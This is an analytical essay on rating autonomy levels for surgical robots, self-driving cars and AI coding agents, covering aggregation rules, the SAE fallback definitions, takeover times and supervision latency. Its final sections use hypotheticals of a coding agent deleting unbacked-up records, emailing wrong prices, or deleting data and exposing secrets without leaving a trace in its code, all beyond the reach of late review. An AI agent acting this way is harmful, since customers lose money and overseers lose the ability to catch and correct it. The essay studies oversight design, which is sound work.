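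The TSolution One raises a similar problem. Attanasio and colleagues say a Level 3 robot must also update its plan during the task, and they call a machine that can't adapt to large changes "automatic" rather than autonomous. LASR's definition of Level 3 also includes updating the plan. But in its summary of the TSolution One, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* mentions only that software designs the plan and the robot carries it out. If the robot can't revise the plan once cutting has begun, a strict rater could put it at Level 2.

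*White paper* (Gumbs, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) describes Level 3 differently, as a robot having more than one autonomous action for the surgeon to choose from. A blood vessel sealer with one setting is therefore at Level 2, while ultrasonic shears with three sealing settings are at Level 3. Yang's Level 3 also gives the human a choice, but between strategies the system has generated for the task rather than settings the manufacturer built in.

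The *White paper* presents this as the consensus of a journal's editorial board. Only 22 of the 60 board members joined the video conference, and 17 answered the survey, so the consensus is weak evidence of how surgeons in general would rate these tools.

### How LASR rated 49 robots

The LASR researchers screened 37,981 FDA database records and read 6,445 documents in full. They identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, including 15 older systems that gained new clearances in that period.

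| LASR level | Robots | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 86% | Da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 | 8% | Senhance, AquaBeam |
| 3 | 3 | 6% | TSolution One |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0% | None |

Because a robot's LASR level is based on its highest capability, a robot that does one task automatically and leaves the rest to the surgeon has the same level as one that does ten tasks automatically. This suits a review meant to show how far the technology has come, but it is less informative about a typical operation.

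One researcher screened the records and identified the robots. The main text doesn't mention a second rater or report a figure for agreement. Even a high percent agreement would be weak evidence that the ratings are reliable, because so many robots are at Level 1. The seven robots above Level 1 are the hard ones to rate, and moving even one of them to another level changes the results noticeably. If a second rater put the TSolution One at Level 2, the share of robots at Level 3 would fall from 6% to 4%.

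The order of the robots can also change depending on whether they are rated by planning or by cutting. The other two robots at Level 3 are the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplants, and the iSR'obot Mona Lisa, which helps take samples from the prostate. The Mona Lisa proposes a plan for the biopsy and positions the needle guide automatically. LASR puts it above AquaBeam because it drafts its own plan. But if a doctor still pushes the needle in, a rater who looks at who does the cutting would put the Mona Lisa below AquaBeam, which removes tissue itself.

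Later writers can overlook this distinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (Petrella and Rizzo, 2026) repeats the LASR figures but describes the 6% of robots at Level 3 as able to perform tasks "such as suturing or tissue manipulation". Those three robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

Petrella and Rizzo also leave plan-making out of the definition. Their Level 2 robot performs specific subtasks and their Level 3 robot performs entire tasks, so the level depends on where one task ends and the next begins. Milling is an entire task if the job is to shape the bone, but only a subtask if the job is to replace the knee. LASR avoids this problem because its Level 2 can cover either a few movements or a complete task.

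### One operation, four rules

The following knee replacement and its times are invented. The surgeon approves the plan before the operation starts and watches the robot cut, with an emergency stop within reach. Each step's level is based on LASR's definitions, which were written for whole robots.

| Step | Who does what | Minutes | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and close the knee | The surgeon works by hand | 30 | 0 |
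| Locate the bone, then test and fit the implant | The surgeon moves tools that the system tracks | 45 | 1 |
| Mill the bone | The robot cuts to a plan that its software drafted and the surgeon approved | 20 | 3 |
| Change cutters | The robot chooses the next cutter and fits it once the surgeon approves | 5 | 4 |

Suppose four raters accept every entry in this table. They can still give the operation four different levels:

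| Aggregation rule | Level |
|---|---|
| Highest part | 4 |
| Lowest part | 0 |
| Share of time: the level that applies for the most minutes | 1 |
| Who decides: the level of the step that depends on how much bone to remove | 3 |

If the highest-rated part of an operation sets the level of the whole, five minutes of changing cutters determine that level. LASR also uses the highest capability, but its Level 4 concerns the plan for the surgery, so it would presumably exclude the cutter changes and rate the operation Level 3. Raters who follow the highest-part rule will therefore reach the same level only if they also agree on which parts count.

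The lowest-part rule assigns Level 0 to any operation in which a surgeon does one step by hand, so it is nearly useless for comparing today's robots. But it would be sensible for a hospital that wanted to know whether it could operate without a surgeon present.

The share of time at each level depends on when the rater starts timing. Suppose that locating the bone takes 15 of the 45 minutes in the second row, and that the rater times only the period from the start of that step to the end of the milling. Level 1 then applies for 15 minutes, Level 3 for 20 and Level 4 for 5, so the level that applies longest changes from 1 to 3. The shares also depend on the robot's speed. If a faster robot milled the bone in 10 minutes, Level 1 would again apply longest, even though the robot would be doing no less of the work.

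Under the who-decides rule, a robot's level doesn't depend on speed or cutter changes, but raters must judge how much the surgeon contributed to the plan. If the surgeon discards the software's draft and draws a new one, the milling step looks more like Level 2. LASR allows the surgeon to revise a Level 3 plan but doesn't specify how much revision would lower the level. If raters assessed each operation separately, the same robot could be at Level 3 in one and Level 2 in another.

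### Does a finer division help?

Dividing an operation into parts may not settle the dispute, because raters who agree about every part can still disagree about the rule for combining the parts into one level. The invented operation supports this objection, and a finer division can make the dispute worse.

Suppose the raters had divided the operation into only two parts, preparing the bone (Level 3) and everything else (Level 1). The highest-part rule would give 3 and the lowest-part rule would give 1, a gap of two levels. With four parts, the gap is four levels. If the level of a part lies between the levels of its pieces, splitting the part can never lower the highest level or raise the lowest one. Splitting can therefore widen the gap between raters who use these two rules, or leave it unchanged, but it can't narrow it.

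Dividing an operation into finer tasks also requires raters to make more judgements, some of them harder. The two investigators who rated FDA-approved medical devices agreed less about which stage of the clinician's work each device took over than about its overall autonomy. People who rate surgical robots face a similar problem when they decide where planning ends and cutting begins.

Even so, dividing the work helps raters see why one gives a bone-milling robot Level 3 and another gives it Level 4. Once they list who generates, selects, executes and monitors the plan, they can see that they agree on the facts but need a shared rule for assigning the level. Without the list, someone might try to resolve the disagreement by testing the robot. The raters can choose the rule before they rate anything.

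The right rule depends on what the rating is for. A lawyer who wants to know who was responsible for a bad plan should look at whether the surgeon or the robot chose it. An engineer worried about a slipping cutter should look at which of them does the cutting. A hospital planning surgeons' training needs to know which steps they still do by hand. The LASR researchers acknowledge that a level does not fully capture risk, which depends on the procedure.

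Raters could avoid choosing a rule by publishing who performs each of the four functions instead of a level. The entry for the invented robot would be "software drafts, surgeon selects, robot cuts, surgeon watches". A hospital would learn more from this than from a 3 or a 4, but could not always use it to rank two robots. Suppose a second robot cuts to a plan the surgeon drew and monitors its own cutting. The first robot does more of the planning and the second does more of the monitoring, so neither is more autonomous in every respect. To rank them, someone has to decide whether planning or monitoring matters more.

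## Does a car's level depend on who takes over when the system fails?

Raters of surgical robots disagree about how to combine the parts of an operation into one level. For cars, SAE International settled that question by fixing the order in which a rater considers the parts of the driving task. A feature reaches the next level only if it takes over the next part. The part that separates Level 3 from Level 4 is the fallback, which means taking over when the system fails. At that step, the level depends on who the manufacturer intended to take over, and nobody can learn that just by watching the car.

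### How SAE assigns a level

The rules are in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016. It calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to hazards, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not longer-term choices such as where to go and when to leave. Each feature has an operational design domain, the conditions its manufacturer built it for, such as motorways in good weather.

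SAE defines fallback as the response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably, or to the car leaving its operational design domain. A human can drive on or stop, while an automated system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may park on the hard shoulder or stop in its lane.

SAE's criteria amount to five yes-or-no questions about a feature, asked in order. The feature's level is the number of yeses before the first "no", so a feature that gets five yeses is Level 5.

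| Question | Level if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does it continuously control steering or speed? | 0 |
| Does it control both at once? | 1 |
| Does it also watch the road and respond to whatever happens there? | 2 |
| Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is needed? | 3 |
| Can it drive anywhere a typical driver could? | 4 |

Specialists can disagree as early as the first question. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the levels, puts lane keeping assistance at Level 1. SAE leaves it off the scale because it only intervenes for a moment. The dispute is probably about the name, since the study describes a system that keeps the car centred in its lane, which SAE calls lane centring and also puts at Level 1.

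Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who watches the road. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, gave Super Cruise as an example of Level 2 in an interview for *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021). Super Cruise is a General Motors system that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It doesn't guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so the driver has to watch the road, and a camera checks that they do.

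At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond if the car asks them to take over. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear without monitoring it. The person must also notice an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, even if the car makes no request. At Level 4 the same person is a passenger and may sleep.

The 2021 edition seems to be the latest. A standards catalogue lists its international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision. Work on a replacement began in August 2023, according to an entry under the same title from DIN, the German standards body.

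### The manufacturer's intention

SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, because the level describes the roles the manufacturer intended for the feature and its user. If the user of a Level 3 feature falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the user is still responsible for taking over if the system fails. Similarly, a Level 5 feature doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle.

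The same rule applies to test vehicles. If a company employs a test driver to supervise a Level 4 feature it is developing, SAE considers it incorrect to call the feature Level 2. The level therefore doesn't quite match capability, permission or practice. The feature may not yet be capable of driving safely alone, the company doesn't permit it to, and in practice the test driver supervises it throughout.

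This rule is useful because a driver needs to know before setting off whether they may look away. If the level changed with performance, they would find out only after something had gone wrong. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes a feature's level and operational design domain together as the developer's promise to the public. But the public can learn little from a promise about how often the developer keeps it. Suppose a Level 4 feature fails to stop safely in one of every hundred breakdowns. Under SAE's rule it is still Level 4, though a bad one, while an engineer who rates measured capability might refuse to call it Level 4.

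### A motorway feature that stops the car

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and asks the driver to take over. Nobody responds, so it brakes to a halt in its lane and switches on its hazard lights. An observer might well call this Level 4, because the car dealt with the problem alone. But the feature could be at any of three levels:

| What the manufacturer expects of the driver | Who performs the fallback | Level |
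|---|---|---|
| To watch the road throughout | The driver | 2 |
| To respond when the car asks | The driver | 3 |
| Nothing, so the driver may sleep | The system | 4 |

SAE notes that some Level 2 features brake to a full stop if the driver doesn't confirm that they are supervising. At Level 3, SAE calls such a stop a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a vehicle function that the scale doesn't cover. At Level 4, a stop in the lane can be a minimal risk condition, and so part of the fallback. Two experts therefore couldn't settle a car's level from a video of it stopping.

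Both Level 3 and Level 4 systems may ask the driver to take over. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a Level 3 driver must do so to keep the trip safe, while a Level 4 driver needs to do so only to reach the destination. For example, a Level 4 motorway feature may alert the driver shortly before the motorway ends, but if the driver is asleep, it stops the car safely. By this rule, a feature that pulled over safely every kilometre and waited for the driver to restart the journey could be Level 4, though few people would think of it as highly autonomous.

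A car's level depends on whether the system can always complete the fallback. Wendling described a Level 3 car that notices a failure and pulls onto the shoulder. It remains at Level 3 because it couldn't do this on a bridge with no shoulder. But stopping in the lane can also count as a minimal risk condition, and the right choice depends on the state of the car and the road. A rater who thinks stopping in a live motorway lane is acceptable could put the feature at Level 4, while one who thinks it too dangerous would keep it at Level 3.

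The SAE standard is also ambiguous because it separates Levels 3 and 4 by what a feature can do, but bases the user's role on the manufacturer's instructions. Suppose a feature can always bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but the manual tells the driver to stay awake and respond to requests to take over. A rater who goes by capability will choose Level 4, and one who goes by the manual will choose Level 3.

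### Inagaki and Sheridan's objection to Level 3

Under the 2016 edition of SAE's standard, a Level 3 system asks the driver to take over and disengages "an appropriate time" later. If the driver hasn't taken over by then, nobody is driving. Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) criticised that edition and asked what the car should do if the driver doesn't respond.

They used the 1978 scale that Sheridan co-wrote, with one later addition at 6.5, to generate alternatives:

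| Design | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|
| Baseline, as they read SAE's Level 3 | The system switches off after a set time |
| Level 5 on the 1978 scale | The system keeps control and tries to stop the car safely |
| Level 6 | The system switches off after a set time, but the driver can refuse the handover, and then it stops the car |
| Level 6.5 | The system switches off almost at once |

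They then compared the designs by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by how likely each one is. Let p be the probability that the driver takes over, a the value of a successful takeover, b the value of a safe stop by the system, and c the cost of nobody being in control. The first two designs score as follows:

baseline = p × a − (1 − p) × c

Level 5 design = p × a + (1 − p) × b

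The Level 5 design is better by (1 − p) × (b + c), which is positive if drivers sometimes fail to respond. The Level 6 design comes second because a driver who feels unable to take over can at least refuse. The baseline is third, and the 6.5 design is last because a driver with so little warning is less likely to take over and more likely to do it badly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers respond 95% of the time, a is 1, b is 0.8 and c is 10. The baseline then scores 0.45 and the Level 5 design 0.99. Inagaki and Sheridan assumed that drivers would respond equally often in both designs, although drivers who know that the car will stop by itself may not hurry. With these values, that wouldn't change the ranking, because the Level 5 design would score 0.8 even if no driver responded.

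The more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes the car can stop safely. A working backup obviously makes a system better, but manufacturers build Level 3 features because they can't guarantee one in every situation. The failure that prompts the request to take over may also prevent the car from stopping safely. The argument establishes that a Level 3 car should try to stop if the driver doesn't respond, but not that it will succeed.

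Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that a level was missing between 3 and 4. In their preferred design, the driver is expected to respond, but the system performs the fallback if the driver doesn't. They thought the first feature ruled out Level 4 and the second ruled out Level 3. They noted that SAE's first edition, from 2014, had described such a system under the name "high automation". SAE International's *J3016* (2016) described the revised edition as preserving the original functional distinctions, but they read it as having dropped this one. They proposed either restoring the old level or rewriting Level 3 so that the system could perform the fallback when the driver didn't.

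The 2021 edition partly resolves this. Its Level 4 explicitly covers a motorway feature that alerts the driver and stops safely if they don't respond, so their preferred design now counts as Level 4 if the stop is guaranteed. A Level 3 feature may also perform the fallback in some circumstances, but SAE still doesn't require a Level 3 car to do anything when the driver ignores a request to take over. In reply to a related worry, Wendling said the car must deal with every time-critical emergency before it hands over control, which protects a driver who is slow to respond but not one who never does.

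### Other schemes

China's 2021 national standard, GB/T 40429, comes closer to what Inagaki and Sheridan wanted. Its levels also run from 0 to 5, but at Level 3 the system must monitor whether the user can take over, and must act to reduce the risk if the user doesn't respond to a request to do so. A feature that switched off after an ignored request could satisfy SAE's definition of Level 3 but not China's.

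The two standards also define Level 0 differently. SAE doesn't count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0, "no driving automation", as is a car with no such features. China's Level 0 is "emergency assistance" and includes emergency braking. The Chinese scale excludes ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and doesn't react to traffic.

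Some schemes remove the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. Kim and colleagues describe MEDIATOR, a research project that sorted driving into three modes to help drivers and put SAE's Levels 3 and 4 in the same one. The motorway feature's classification would then be undisputed. But drivers could no longer tell from the mode whether it is safe to fall asleep, which is the most useful information SAE's scale gives them.

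### Are the levels for engineers or for everyone?

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the levels are a hopeless way to inform the public. In Streetsblog's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, he criticised a survey that asked drivers to define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and marked their answers against SAE's standard. The survey accepted descriptions of Levels 4 and 5, but SAE reserves "full" automation for Level 5, so descriptions of Level 4 should have been marked wrong. SAE also advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it in several senses. The survey came from the research company J.D. Power, a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a group that educates the public about automated vehicles. Koopman argued that if these organisations couldn't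 apply the standard correctly, ordinary drivers had little chance of doing so.

Carmakers have a similar worry. Their American trade association, Auto Innovators (2022), wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over how Level 2 differs from the levels above it, especially in what the human in the driver's seat has to do. Mistakes are most dangerous at this boundary, because a Level 2 driver who thinks they have a Level 3 feature will stop watching the road.

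Better wording may not be enough to make the levels clear to consumers. *Towards a human-centric taxonomy of automation types* reports surveys that tested SAE's levels against a set written for consumers. The consumer set had mixed results, and with both sets people were best at telling apart the two ends of the scale. The researchers suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". That would work well for Levels 2 and 4, but a Level 3 user is riding until the car signals them to take over, and then has to drive.

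Wendling defended J3016 as an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public". It is also a convention that could have been different but is at least complete and consistent. Without it, Wendling said, people wouldn't have the vocabulary to argue about it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), published by SAE, similarly argues that the standard first gave engineers common terms and later came to recognise the roles of humans.

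The defence is only partly convincing, because SAE's own guiding principles say the document should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". Kim and colleagues found that journalists, car sellers and policymakers also use the levels. However, the owners' manuals they examined for Level 2 systems didn't mention the levels, and policymakers tended to describe specific features instead when they wrote rules. The evidence on policymakers came from a workshop with seven experts, so it is suggestive at most.

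SAE insists that its levels are nominal rather than ordinal, so a higher level does not mean a better or more sophisticated system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build.

This is a fair warning against treating levels as a measure of technical progress. But the levels are ordered, since each one from 1 to 5 adds to what the system did at the level before, and SAE describes a "step-wise progression" through them. Whether they are ordered also affects how researchers should measure agreement, because weighted kappa is a reasonable choice for ordered levels but not for unordered classes.

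### Remote drivers and remote advisers

When nobody is in the driver's seat, the person who takes over may be in an office. Wendling called this one of the thorniest issues in the 2021 revision. The example in Brooke and Visnic's interview is a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car alerts someone at the fleet's operations centre, who can respond in two ways that a passenger might not be able to tell apart. If they watch through the car's cameras and steer it around with a joystick, they are driving remotely, and the car is Level 3. If they send instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, they are only assisting, and the car is Level 4.

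An expert could use the standard's text to dispute the Level 3 rating. SAE International also describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down and parks at the side of the road before a remote driver takes it back to its yard. The vehicle stays at Level 4, presumably because it had completed the fallback before the human took over. The car behind the double-parked vehicle has also stopped before anyone touches the joystick. It looks like Level 4 if that stop counts as a minimal risk condition, but Wendling's Level 3 makes more sense if the car is merely waiting in traffic and needs a human to continue the driving task.

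Another objection to the Level 4 rating is that a human sometimes does part of the driving task. In one of SAE's examples of remote assistance, a car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE holds that the car is still performing the whole dynamic driving task, but SAE's own definition of that task includes recognising and classifying objects, which the human did in this case.

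Koopman raises this objection in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, about unidentified objects and the colour of traffic lights. SAE could reply that the assistant advises on a single event, whereas a driver acts continuously in real time. That difference is real, but the assistant still recognised the bag. If a rater decided that the human had done part of the driving task, the sequence of questions would stop at Level 2, which makes no sense for a car with no driver. The scale has no level for a car that does nearly all the driving but sometimes needs a human to identify what is in front of it.

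Koopman regards "driver or assistant?" as the wrong question and lists six roles instead: operating the vehicle, supervising it, making decisions at its request, responding to incidents, standing by and doing maintenance. The difference between supervising and deciding is especially useful for judging autonomy because it depends on whether the person has to notice a problem or can wait for the car to detect it and request a decision.

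The choice of words also affects who is responsible for mistakes. Koopman says robotaxi companies hold that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety, and traces this position to an industry consortium's guidance, which states that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (the dynamic driving task). He replies that assistants' mistakes have already triggered incidents on the road. His essay doesn't show how common these incidents are, but one is enough to disprove the claim that an assistant's answer never affects safety.

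### Robotaxis in late 2026

Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents at the start of December 2026, and that a fully driverless service had just opened on the Las Vegas Strip. Journalists tend to assign the level to the car rather than to its driving feature, as Božović did in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026). This would be a mistake for a privately owned car, but SAE accepts that the two levels are effectively the same for a vehicle designed only for driverless use.

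The level still depends on what the company intends its staff to do:

| Who is involved | The company's design | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| An employee in the car watches the road and intervenes | The finished service won't need the employee | 4 |
| An employee in the car watches the road and intervenes | The finished service will always need the employee | 2 |
| A remote employee drives when the car can't continue safely | The car relies on this person for the fallback | 3 |
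| A remote employee answers the car's questions | The car performs the fallback itself | 4 |

The first two robotaxis would look identical and rely equally on a human. They are two levels apart only because of the company's plans. A city official who wanted to know how much the car was doing alone that day would be right to treat both as supervised, while an engineer applying SAE's standard would be right to assign them different levels. Koopman has also warned that a company can use a test driver's presence to claim Level 2 and escape stricter rules.

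A safety monitor in the passenger seat is harder to classify if they have no steering wheel or pedals, only a button that stops the car. Under SAE's definitions, a passenger who can demand an emergency stop is still a passenger. But if the monitor's job is to watch the road and press the button before a collision, Koopman would call them a supervisor, because they must notice danger without being asked. Raters may therefore see the monitor as a passenger in a Level 4 car if they go by the controls, or as someone doing part of a driver's work if they go by the job description.

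A robotaxi with no human monitor still relies on people. Koopman reports that remote assistance sessions are frequent and expects robotaxis to need them for the foreseeable future. A robotaxi that needed advice on every trip and one that needed it once a month could both be Level 4, as long as each could reach a minimal risk condition on its own. But they would differ greatly in how many staff they needed and how much harm a distracted assistant could do. Koopman therefore wants states and cities to be able to regulate the people in each role, whatever level the company claims for the car.

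## Does the level depend on how quickly a human can step in?

A remote employee may have a button that stops a robotaxi, but pressing it after a crash helps nobody. Whether that person provides real supervision depends on supervision latency, the delay before their correction takes effect. Supervision can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone

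The time to act includes any delay before the machine responds. A human who must approve an action in advance can take as long as they like, provided they read and understand the request, but one who watches the machine work or checks the results later has to step in quickly enough.

### A car at motorway speed

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. When the system needs the driver, it issues a takeover demand and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop by itself, which SAE's Level 3 doesn't require. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to stop, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may begin immediately.

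The driver is not guaranteed these ten seconds before every hazard. If the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must make the demand early enough to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. It then needs about 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal maximum for such a stop. Unless it slows down in the meantime, it must alert the driver at least 524 metres ahead.

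For an unexpected event, the car only has to make the demand when it detects the problem. If a load falls off a lorry and lands 100 metres ahead, a car at that speed will reach it in 2.8 seconds. The driver can take over in time for the exit but not for the fallen load, so the regulation requires the car itself to brake as hard as necessary in an emergency.

The car must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movements. In the slowest case the regulation permits, the car takes 30 seconds to detect that a sleeping driver is unavailable, another 15 to issue a takeover demand, and at least ten more to begin stopping. By then it may have travelled two kilometres.

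### How long drivers take to resume control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments measured the time from a warning, or from the hazard itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long drivers chose to wait more than how fast they could react.

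Comparisons within the same experiments give a better idea of what slows drivers down:

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | −1.41 seconds |

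The results for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Estimates of how much having a warning helps also differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found that a warning cut takeover time by 0.58 seconds, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts cut it by 64.7%.

A safety rule has to allow for slow drivers, so ten seconds can't be judged only against the average of 2.72. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment they list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. About one driver in a thousand would need more than ten seconds if those times followed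 a symmetrical bell curve, but about one in eighty would if they followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side.

An earlier warning isn't always better, because drivers may treat a very early one as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will take to step in and add a buffer. The time allowed would then vary with the driver and the situation, even in the same car.

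Almost all of these 129 experiments used simulators, and only five took place in real cars. Liang and colleagues also cite records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers in such records are usually trained test drivers, so an ordinary driver reading a message would probably be slower.

Takeover time is also shorter than supervision latency. Liang and colleagues stop measuring it when the driver turns the wheel by about two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way, and the car may still be in danger at that point. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves into another car would still have a short takeover time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the combined results don't measure the quality of a takeover, and that individual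 drivers could take much longer than the averages.

### A surgical robot with an emergency stop

In this invented example, a robot is milling bone when its cutter drifts off the approved plan at 2 millimetres per second, towards a nerve 3 millimetres away. The surgeon is watching with a finger on the emergency stop. Noticing the drift takes 1 second, deciding and pressing the button takes 0.5 seconds, and the cutter takes 0.2 seconds to halt. The surgeon therefore needs 1.7 seconds to stop the cutter, but it reaches the nerve after 1.5.

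If the robot cut at half the speed, the surgeon would have 3 seconds and could stop it in time. The robot's LASR level would not change, because the surgeon would still approve the plan and the robot would carry it out. Two specialists could therefore agree that the robot is Level 3 but disagree about whether the surgeon's supervision protects the patient.

An emergency stop can also only prevent further damage. If the cutter has already removed bone that the implant needed, the surgeon can't put it back.

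### A software agent reviewed the next morning

Suppose a coding agent finishes work at 11 p.m. and a programmer reviews it at 9 a.m. The latency is at least ten hours, which may be perfectly safe or far too long:

| What the agent did | When it becomes too late | Can the review prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a faulty change that takes effect only if the programmer accepts it | Only once the programmer accepts it | Yes |
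| Deleted records that a backup keeps for a week | After a week | Mostly, though the records are missing overnight |
| Deleted records that had no backup | Immediately | No |
| Emailed the wrong prices to customers | Immediately | No |

The programmer also has to find the mistake. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that an agent can delete data with a command or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the finished code. A programmer who reviews only the code may never notice.

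One solution is to require advance approval for actions that nobody can reverse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes always requiring approval for such actions, and cites an essay in which other decisions go on a list that the operator reads in the morning. This division is sensible under the latency test.

The same guide describes letting an agent perform a type of action without approval once humans have accepted about 95% of its requests unchanged. The threshold comes from one practitioner's article and isn't based on any measurement. An agent could also reach it if its users approved requests without reading them.

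### When raters disagree about late review

Suppose an agent puts wrong prices on a shop's website at 11 p.m. By the time a programmer corrects them at 9 a.m., 40 customers have paid too much. The shop refunds them by noon. One rater says the agent was under human oversight, because a person found the mistake and the customers got their money back. Another says it was not, because the customers were without that money overnight and a refund only compensates them for that.

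The raters accept all the times recorded in the log, but disagree about whether a refund undoes the harm. They might also disagree about what oversight is for. Someone who thinks oversight should prevent each mistake will say the review came too late, while someone who thinks it should keep the agent from repeating mistakes may be satisfied.

A scale can settle the dispute by specifying when the human has to act. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) proposes five tiers of autonomy. At T2 a person approves every material action. At T4 the agent acts within limits that software enforces, without approval at the time, and a person finds out afterwards. Both raters would have to put the shop's agent outside T2, even if they still disagreed about whether the refunds undid the harm.

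They could still disagree about the first agent in the table, whose change has no effect until the programmer accepts it. If they count putting the change into use as the material action, a person approves it first, as at T2. If they count writing the change as a material action, the agent took it without approval, and the review resembles the notice at T4.

Some systems must act before a person could approve each decision. Hsu and colleagues' example of T4 is software that accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds. A person can review its decisions later and change its rules, but can't approve each payment without making the customer wait.

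### Neglect tolerance

An older measure of a robot's autonomy is its neglect tolerance, the time a user can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Olsen and Goodrich proposed this measure in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. In their example, a robot travels in whatever direction the user gives it and stops when it meets a tree or rock. The further it can go before it needs help, the higher its neglect tolerance.

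They used this to calculate how much of a person's time a robot takes up. If IE is the effort of instructing it, measured roughly as time, and NT is its neglect tolerance:

attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

number of robots one person can run = (IE + NT) / IE

A robot that needs one minute of instruction and then works for nine has an attention demand of 0.1, so one person could in theory run ten of them. If half the speed were still acceptable, a slower robot could work for 18 minutes before reaching the same obstacle, and one person could run 19. Its apparent autonomy would nearly double even though it navigated no better. Olsen and Goodrich recognised this problem and recommended using neglect tolerance alongside other measures.

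They suggested two ways to measure it. Researchers can place the robot at random starting points and time how long it keeps making progress, or they can watch people use the robot and time how long passes before it needs help or the user gives a new instruction. The second method also reflects the user's trust, since a nervous user will step in sooner. In a companion study, *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich gave operators a second task to do while they ran the robot.

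Neglect tolerance can mislead people about safety because it measures when a machine stops being useful, not when it becomes dangerous. The robot that halts at a tree needs frequent attention, but it does no harm if nobody comes. A coding agent may appear to be making good progress while it deletes the wrong files.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use measured something close to Olsen and Goodrich's second version. It timed turns, the stretches Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also steady. The 99.9th percentile grew to over 45 minutes, but only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long.

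Those longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. If so, the length of these turns can fall without any change in the agent.

Like neglect tolerance, turn length depends on speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast. If a ten-minute turn were spent entirely on producing output, the faster mode would cut it to four minutes. The agent would look less autonomous by this measure, although it had done the same work and its user had less time to intervene.

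Claude Code also cuts its own turns short by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When the agent asks, the human doesn't have to notice the problem first, and so should be able to step in sooner. But the agent has to ask at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

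### What a count of approvals misses

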